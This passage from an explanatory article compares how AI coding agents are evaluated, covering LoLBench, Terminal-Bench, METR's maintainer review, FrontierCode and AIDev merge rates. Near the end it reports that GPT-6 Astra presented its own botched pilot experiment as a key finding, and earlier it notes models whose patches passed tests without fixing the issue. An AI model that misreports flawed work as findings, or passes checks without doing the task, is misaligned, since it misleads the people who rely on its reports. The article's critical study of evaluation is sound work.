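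The 61% shows that the developers' tests alone would have missed many plausible mistakes, as developers' tests did in SWE-bench. The 96% is weaker evidence that the final tests are thorough, because the agents wrote many of them to catch these mutants. A second set of mutants, hidden from the test writers, would be a fairer check.

Extra tests can also reject correct code, so Peng and colleagues threw out any added test that called internal code or used a new name that the proposal didn't mention. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` would have broken this rule.

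### Three scores from the same runs

The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and harness, three of which are in the table. Each combination had one scored attempt at each task. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, Codex is OpenAI's, and GLM-5.2 is a model from Z.ai.

| Harness and model | Tasks resolved | Proposal sections completed | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 14.0% | 26.3% | 52.7% |
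| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Codex, GLM-5.2 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 32.0% |

All three scores for Opus 5 come from the same 100 attempts. It passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests, but a section counts as completed only if every test linked to it passes, and a task counts as resolved only if the pass-to-pass tests succeed as well. The researchers pool the tests from all the tasks, so tasks with many tests count for more, and the 52.7% doesn't measure how much of a typical proposal Opus completed.

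The order of the two Codex rows depends on the score. GLM-5.2 passed more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol but completed about a third as many sections. To see how this can happen, suppose three sections have two tests each and a fourth has 14. A model that passes only 13 of the fourth section's tests passes 65% of all tests but completes no sections. A model that passes only the six tests in the smaller sections passes 30% of all tests but completes three of the four sections.

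GLM's high test score in Codex probably came from a few tasks with many tests. In the other four harnesses, GLM passed only 16.9% to 20.6% of the tests, but it completed 2.5% to 5.6% of the sections, about the same share as in Codex. The section score therefore seems to be a more consistent measure of how much of the proposals GLM could implement.

The pass-to-pass results show how often agents damaged existing features. An agent that changed nothing would pass all of these tests, but Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 73.0%. A single build failure can make many tests fail, so this doesn't mean that 27% of the features had separate faults.

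### Labelling failures from the logs

For the first diagnosis, Peng and colleagues defined 24 kinds of mistake and grouped them into seven stages, including planning, localization and editing. Fixed rules detect 18 of the 24 kinds by checking which files the agent opened, what it changed and whether it ran any tests. A language model checks for the other six, which concern misunderstood requirements and bad plans. Its input doesn't include the reference solution or whether the attempt failed.

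A failed attempt can have several labels, so the researchers divide the blame among them. A high-confidence label has a weight of 1 and a medium-confidence label has a weight of 0.6. If an attempt has a high-confidence localization mistake and a medium-confidence testing mistake, localization gets 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%, of the blame and testing gets 37.5%.

The average agent had about 93 failures with usable logs. The equivalent of 30.9 of these were attributed to localization and 25.3 to editing, although editing had the largest share for nine of the 28 agents.

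Nearly all of the localization share came from one label, which applies when an agent edits only some of the files that the developers changed. The developers' changes covered 65 files on average, so many unfinished attempts would fit that description whatever had stopped the agent.

The label can also identify the wrong stage as the cause of a failure. Suppose the developers of the expense tracker added yen by editing the parser, the converter and the report writer. An agent puts all the new code in the converter. That placement would have worked, but the agent divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying. The rule would record a localization failure because the agent edited only one of the three files, even though the arithmetic error caused the failure.

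The published labels cover only failed attempts. Applying the same rules to successful attempts would show whether agents that resolved a task also left some of the developers' files untouched. If they did, missing those files could not by itself explain the failures. The labels also have no category for a faulty test, and neither do the labels that GPT-5 assigned to failures on SWE-Bench Pro.

According to the logs, 60% of the steps agents took before they began repairing failed attempts went to localization. Depending on the agent, they opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, but edited only 37% to 65%. Agents evidently opened some of the right files without recognising that they needed to change them, or found another way to make the change.

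### Changing one input

For the second diagnosis, Peng and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave three agents the same proposals with a file tree and an interface specification from the reference solution. The file tree shows how the developers arranged the files, and the interface specification describes the functions and classes that other code can use.

| Harness and model | Resolved, proposal only | Resolved, with additions | Sections completed, proposal only | Sections completed, with additions |
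|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 14% | 34% | 26.3% | 42.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% | 4.0% | 17.7% |

Supplying the missing information raised resolved rates by 16 to 22 points, too much to put down to chance even with one attempt per task. This is better evidence of a cause than the labels because the model, harness, tasks and tests stayed the same, and nobody had to decide from a log which of an agent's mistakes mattered.

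But the additions gave agents several kinds of help. The file tree shows where code belongs, which helps with localization. The interface specification shows how the developers divided the work and what each function receives and returns, which helps with design. The specification also supplies names. Peng and colleagues checked the added tests for names missing from the proposals, but if any original tests depended on such names, the specification would have helped agents pass those tests without improving their code.

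Running the agents once with only the file tree and once with only the specification would separate some of these effects. The same problem arose with SWE-Bench Pro, where Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the function names together.

Even when given the developers' layout and interfaces, Opus 5 still failed 66 of the 100 tasks.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. Models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code and finding the right place to edit, and few into editing or testing. The paper concludes that agents rely on familiar features of well-known projects to find their way around. The rewritten code may also have been harder to read, which would slow down even an agent that had never seen the original.

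### Testing localization alone

A benchmark can also measure localization without requiring a repair. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 848 issues from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. For each issue, the agent had to return the five most relevant regions of code, each given as a file and a range of lines.

To build the answer key for each issue, the researchers took the lines that every agent run that solved the issue had read, had a language model add other important passages, and checked the results by hand. The key averages 1,578 lines per issue.

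General-purpose coding agents found about two-thirds of the relevant files but only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. Zhang and colleagues call this a central bottleneck, but their repair experiment suggests that the missing lines mattered less than one would expect from the percentages. On 150 of the issues, they hid everything except the regions a method had chosen and had the same repair agent attempt a fix.

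| Who or what chose the code | Relevant lines found | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL, a specialised search agent | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 19.4% | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| TF-IDF, a keyword search | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| Random choice | 0.4% | 4.7% |

CoSIL found four times as many of the relevant lines as Codex, but the repair agent's resolution rate was only 9 percentage points higher with CoSIL's selections. Codex may have found the lines that mattered most, since its regions overlapped about half of those in the answer key. Successful agents also read code that turns out not to matter, and some of that code may be in the answer key.

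Even when it was told which code to fix, the repair agent failed on about 40% of the issues. Other agents had solved all of them, so finding the code was not the only difficulty. Hiding the rest of the project may also have made the repairs harder.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed the agent different shares of the answer key. On easier issues, the success rate stayed low until the agent could see more than half of the relevant regions, then jumped as that share rose from 50% to 75%. Once it could see three-quarters, adding irrelevant code did little harm. On harder issues, extra context made much less difference. Missing relevant code therefore seems to hurt an agent more than reading too much code.

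SWE-Explore leaves out any issue that fewer than two agents had solved, because such an issue would have no answer key. It therefore can't show how often poor localization causes failures on tasks that almost every agent fails, such as most of those in LoLBench.

An agent can also repair a bug without being able to say exactly where it is. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding, repairing and writing tests for the same 83 bugs. Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 57 of them but named exactly the right lines for only 17. Localization was harder in one respect, because the agent saw the change that had introduced the bug but not the description of symptoms it received for the repair task. An exact match is also a stricter standard than a working repair.

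Scoring the tasks separately revealed strengths that a single score would hide. On average across three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 65.9% of the bugs and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, repaired 43.8%. But Qwen wrote a successful test for 73.1% of the bugs and Sol for 64.3%. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its repair rate from 59.0% to 67.1%, but its localization score fell from 33.7% to 31.9%.

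### The range on Terminal-Bench

When a log shows that an agent failed to find the right file, the cause may be the model's reasoning or the harness's search tools. Terminal-Bench offers one way to investigate the cause, because many teams have submitted results for the same model in different harnesses.

Terminal-Bench tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems from a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark's makers provide a standard harness, Terminus 2, which works with any model.

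The Claude Opus 4.6 scores mentioned earlier come from this version. They range from 58.0% with Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% with a harness called ForgeCode, though both of these scores are uncertain. With Terminus 2, the model scored 62.9%.

Faulty tasks may have lowered the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 changed 28 of the 89 tasks in May, and the largest gains came on tasks that agents had failed because of problems such as mismatched computing resources or faulty specifications. The top of the range is ForgeCode's 79.8%, which would have placed ninth in a list of the ten best version 2.0 results that Snorkel AI showed in July, but ForgeCode is missing from that list. Without ForgeCode, the range would be 58.0% to 75.3%.

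Newer results show smaller gaps between harnesses. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in July, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gap for Claude Fable 5 could be chance. These results don't prove that harnesses now matter less, because they cover only two harnesses per model and scores above 80% leave less room for a good harness to improve the result.

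The leaderboard has since changed versions twice. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced a harder set of tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, that version had 74 tasks, and version 4.0 followed in late August with 66. The Opus 4.6 figures come from an old version, so they can't be compared with current scores.

Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases to show which results remain comparable. A change in the first number means that everyone has to run the agents again. A change in the second means that they only have to regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third means that the old scores are still valid.

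### Models against harnesses

LoLBench allows a more orderly comparison because the same researchers ran every combination of model and harness. Peng and colleagues measured variation as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. For completed sections, this was 62.0% across models in the same harness and 24.0% across harnesses with the same model, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio for fail-to-pass tests was similar.

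The ratio depends heavily on which models the researchers compared. They used the four that ran in all five harnesses, which excluded Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was far ahead of the other three. Recalculating from the published scores without Kimi K3 gives a ratio of about 1.2 for completed sections, so among three models of similar strength, the harness mattered almost as much as the model.

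The harness also made a large difference to Opus 5, which completed 26.3% of the sections in Claude Code and 16.2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Opus resolved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but an average attempt cost $15.30 in Claude Code and $43.60 in mini-SWE-agent.

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) found an even larger harness effect with three small open models. They ran each model in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks each pair of model and harness resolved.

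| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |

Qwen solves 41 more tasks in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, while GLM solves nine fewer. The value of OpenHands therefore depends on the model and can't be given as a fixed number of points. For the same reason, a score from one pairing doesn't show whether the model or the harness is responsible. Someone who had seen only Qwen's 22 in SWE-agent might call Qwen a weak model, and someone who had seen only GLM's 51 might call SWE-agent an excellent harness.

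The lowest scores in the table exaggerate the range somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues left out a testing stage in both Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Without those two harnesses, Qwen's scores still range from 22 to 63.

Qwen solved 79 of the tasks in at least one harness, 16 more than in its best single harness. Some of that gain would come from any six attempts, because more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, as with pass@k on HumanEval. Running Qwen six times on each task in OpenHands would show how much of the gain came from using different harnesses.

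Zhao and colleagues also classified all 1,100 failed attempts and found that a model's most common type of failure sometimes differed between harnesses. A model's typical weaknesses can therefore depend partly on the software around it.

### Noise from the computers

The machines that run an evaluation can change the score too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

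Under the strictest limit, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The system stopped any task that exceeded the limit, even for a moment. Tripling the limit cut these errors to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit altogether cut infrastructure failures by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, because the extra memory also let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing several large data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory, so the choice of limit affects which approach scores better.

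SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, and giving them five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. It also gave every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely run out of time.

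Scores can vary between runs of the same set-up. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Setting the models to pick their most likely output each time did not remove the variation.

None of these effects is large enough to explain the whole Terminal-Bench range for Opus 4.6 or Qwen's 41-task gap, but they make small differences hard to interpret. Most LoLBench agents resolved between zero and five tasks in a single run, so their order within that group means very little.

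Infrastructure problems can also be mistaken for poor coding ability. In LoLBench, 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in OpenCode ended without a log that the researchers could analyse, mostly because they ran out of time. Sol's low test score in that harness, 15.8%, is therefore weak evidence of how well it writes code.

### The case for testing the parts

In June 2026, Gorinova and colleagues proposed component tests to accompany end-to-end scores. The tests would cover the model, its tools, the project information it receives, and the checks it uses to determine whether its work is acceptable. One test might measure how much a set of project instructions helps an agent, or how reliably an agent follows a project's rules. Gorinova and colleagues also want leaderboards to record the exact model, harness and environment, and to require at least one comparison in which something other than the model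 changes.

Component tests can be added while keeping the end-to-end scores, which answers the objection that end-to-end scores reflect real use. Another objection is that testing every component would cost too much. Gorinova and colleagues respond that choosing a system on misleading evidence costs more, and that even one component measure would help. This is plausible, but they give no figures for either cost.

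The third objection is that a reference solution is a reasonable standard for grading. They agree when a task is specified so tightly that only one solution makes sense. For broader tasks, they want tests that accept different designs and checks on whether the new code suits the project. They acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to write such requirements without also dictating how the agent should do the work.

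SWE-Explore is close to what they have in mind. Its scores separated keyword search from coding agents very clearly, and the repair agent did much better with the code that the coding agents chose. Among the better methods, though, large differences in the lines they found led to only small differences in repairs. A component score needs this kind of check against finished work before anyone uses it to decide what to improve. Zhao and colleagues' results also show that a part that helps one model may hinder another, so testing a search tool with one model isn't enough to establish whether the tool is good.

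The proposal comes from six researchers, all at Tessl, a company with a commercial interest in tools for coding agents. They use their own harness, NS2, as the main example and cite Tessl blog posts that propose ways to evaluate such tools. Tessl stands to gain if benchmarks give more credit to the software around the model, but the evidence that this software matters doesn't depend on Tessl. University researchers measured large harness effects in their own experiments for LoLBench and *Pairing Matters*.

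## Maintainer review: code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

Suppose an agent adds support for yen to the expense tracker by copying the whole converter into a second file and changing the exchange rate. The totals are right, so every test passes. A maintainer would probably still send the patch back, because anyone who later fixed a rounding error would have to fix it in both files.

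Gorinova and colleagues argue that hidden unit tests can't detect faults like this, since they check local behaviour and not whether new code fits the project's design. ProgramBench's behavioural tests can't either, because they are intentionally independent of how the code is organised.

### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on how many patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy a maintainer. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

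The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline for good patches and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and would have had a patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

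The baseline acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, there would still be an adjusted gap of between about 16 and 30 points.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This would understate the models' performance if good patches often failed, as OpenAI's audit suggests they sometimes do. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for this error rate barely changed the results.

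Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example, long-winded or inconsistent with the project's standards. How often each reason applied varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 often produced patches whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

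The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents submitted one patch for each task and could not revise it after the review. Human contributors usually can, and some of the human patches had probably improved that way before they were merged. METR's experiment counted a request for changes as a failure, although in a live project it often leads to acceptance. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. It would be fairer to give the agents the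 maintainers' comments and measure how long they take to produce an acceptable patch.

Some other conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and accepted them more readily.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect the project or the reviewer.

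### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards as automatic checks

METR's method requires new reviews for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards once so that software could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

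The criteria cover much more than correct output:

- **The agent's own tests** must fail on the original code, as a benchmark's fail-to-pass tests do.
- **The scope of the change** must stay within limits, such as which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may add.
- **The quality of the code** must satisfy a language model, which compares the patch with a written criterion.

For tasks with many valid designs, another language model adapts the tests to the agent's code before they run. The correct expense tracker that failed because it used the name `to_dollars` instead of `convert_currency` could then pass. But a poor adaptation could also make a test accept wrong code.

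Failing a "blocker", which here means a requirement for merging, sets the score to zero instead of capping it as in ExpertCrowd-SWE.

One task shows what such a blocker can catch. The agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and printed the others directly to the same place. The user sees the correct output. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, although another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed the problem later.

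Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. These scores understate how often the models cleared every blocker, because a patch that does so can still lose marks for lesser faults. A breakdown of the failed blockers would show how many of the patches that failed one worked correctly and fell short only on quality.

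Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the coding agent Devin, which is one of the harnesses used to run the models, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition has also kept the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Its main claim about accuracy is unclear because the announcement gives 81% in one place as the reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in grading errors of both kinds (wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected).

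There are also reasons to take the benchmark seriously. The task writers tried to earn a passing score with deliberately bad solutions, and they wrote valid alternative solutions to expose criteria that were too rigid. The top model in the June ranking came from a company other than the benchmark's developer. But the claim that FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would merge a patch still needs a direct test, in which maintainers review a sample of the models' patches without seeing the scores.

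### Acceptance in live projects

Maintainers make these decisions daily on real pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) uses an earlier version of the collection, ending in June 2025, to compare agents with human developers on popular projects. The last column below excludes pull requests that were still open.

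| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

The paper contrasts the agents' rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But an acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests the researchers count. Copilot has the lowest rate in the first column, but it overtakes Devin once the undecided pull requests are excluded. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a rate of 45% for Copilot, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68.0%. The second study counted only closed pull requests in projects with permissive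 licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. All three studies used versions of AIDev.

The agents also did different work. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but 7.8% of the human ones, and projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. If Codex had written the same proportion of documentation as the humans, its overall acceptance rate would have been about 61% instead of 65%. Copilot gets many of its tasks when a maintainer assigns it an issue (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). Bug fixes made up 42.2% of its pull requests, compared with about 27% for Codex and for humans. Most agents have lower acceptance rates on bug fixes and new features than on documentation.

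Acceptance also depends on reviewers' habits. Codex's accepted pull requests took a median of 18 minutes to merge, compared with 3.9 hours for human ones. The changes may have been simple, or nobody may have looked at them closely. About 58% of the agents' pull requests and 75% of the human ones had no recorded review. Developers mostly run Cursor and Claude Code on their own computers, so they may correct or discard bad code before opening a pull request.

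A pull request can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers read rejected agent pull requests and found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed a build or test. Only a failed build or test is clearly a fault in the code.

The same paper cites a fairer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who looked at pull requests from the same developers and projects and found that those made with Claude Code were merged less often than the human ones. Comparing them this way removes some of the differences between reviewers, though developers may still give an agent different tasks from the ones they do themselves. Gorinova and colleagues count acceptance among the signals closest to the truth about an agent's work, but warn that it arrives late and has many possible causes.

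### Qualities that software can measure

Some qualities that maintainers look for can be measured without a human judge. In RAL-Bench, which Pan and colleagues used for their test of module names, models write complete applications based on 38 open-source Python projects. The benchmark tests whether each application works and measures five other qualities, mostly by comparing the application with the original.

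| Quality | What RAL-Bench measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | An index based on how complex the code's structure is | 36% |
| Security | The number of high-risk warnings from a program that scans the code | 24% |
| Robustness | The share of tests passed on invalid, extreme or unexpected inputs | 16% |
| Efficiency | Running time | 12% |
| Resource use | Memory and processor use | 12% |

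The security score, for example, is (b + 1) / (g + 1), capped at 100%, where b is the number of warnings for the original and g is the number for the model's version. If the original has one warning and the model's version has three, the score is 2/4, or 50%.

The maintainability part of the combined score is r / (1 + r), where r is the maintainability index of the model's code divided by that of the original. Code exactly as maintainable as the original therefore gets 50% on this part, which makes up 36% of the combined score. An exact copy of the original would score about 82% overall (half of the 36%, plus the other 64%), so the 16 models' scores, which ranged from 28.0% to 58.1%, should be compared with 82%, not 100%.

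These measures can also favour programs that do less. GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 30% of the functional tests and GPT-5.2 passed 42%, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher on security (97% to 92%) and maintainability (37% to 34%). A program with missing features may simply have less code for a scanner to flag. The efficiency and resource scores partly avoid this problem because they drop to zero if the application fails the tests used to measure them.

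Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the maintainability index can't measure whether names are good or the architecture is clear. It might also miss the duplicated currency converter, since each copy is as simple as the original. Because the models write each application from scratch, RAL-Bench can't show whether they would follow an existing project's conventions.

### When people grade the finished work

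Two models with similar benchmark results can score quite differently when people grade their work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

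This is weaker evidence about code than METR's study, because much of the work isn't programming. It also involves few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11, so a large difference on a few of them could produce much of a 17-point gap.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

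The October round also shows a mistake that a person can catch by reading the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed the work.

### The price of human judgement

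Reviewers can notice faults that nobody anticipated, such as a duplicated converter or an edit to an unrelated file. But review takes many hours of skilled work. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each to prepare, or over 6,000 hours in total, while ClassEval's 100 tasks took about 500 hours in total. FrontierCode can then grade new models automatically, whereas METR would have to pay its maintainers again to review the new code.

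Reviewers are also inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Not all of these rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers, because standards may have changed since the merges and the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks. Having two or three maintainers review the same patches independently would show how much they disagree. A task graded largely on one maintainer's criteria, as in FrontierCode, may partly measure how well a model matches that person's taste.

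For these reasons, human review works best on a sample of patches that have already passed their tests. The tests remove most of the broken code with little effort, and reviewers can then estimate how much of the rest is acceptable. They can also review a few patches that failed, as METR's reviewers did, to check for tests that are too strict.

### Which faults need the whole codebase

HumanEval scores only what a function returns, but a unit-level benchmark could check much more. The table shows where each kind of fault could be detected.

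| Fault | Could a single-function task expose it? |
|---|---|
| The function is needlessly complicated or badly named | Yes, if someone reads the code |
| It is slow or crashes on invalid input | Yes, with suitable tests |
| The model's own tests don't detect the bug | Yes, by running them on a broken version of the function |
| The code ignores a project convention | Only if the prompt states the convention |
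| It duplicates a function that already exists | No, unless the prompt includes that function |
| The patch edits unrelated files or breaks another feature | No |
| The design makes later changes harder | Rarely |

Adding context to the prompt changes what the task measures, as SWE-Bench Pro's longer descriptions also do. A model given the existing currency converter no longer has to find it or recognise that it is relevant.

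The last fault in the table is hard even for a maintainer to judge, because it depends on what happens to the project later. ChainSWE tests this more directly by giving an agent the next bug to fix in code that an agent has already changed. A benchmark could apply the same idea to `LOG_WARNING` by changing the function to write to a file, running the program again and checking that every line of each warning appears in the file.
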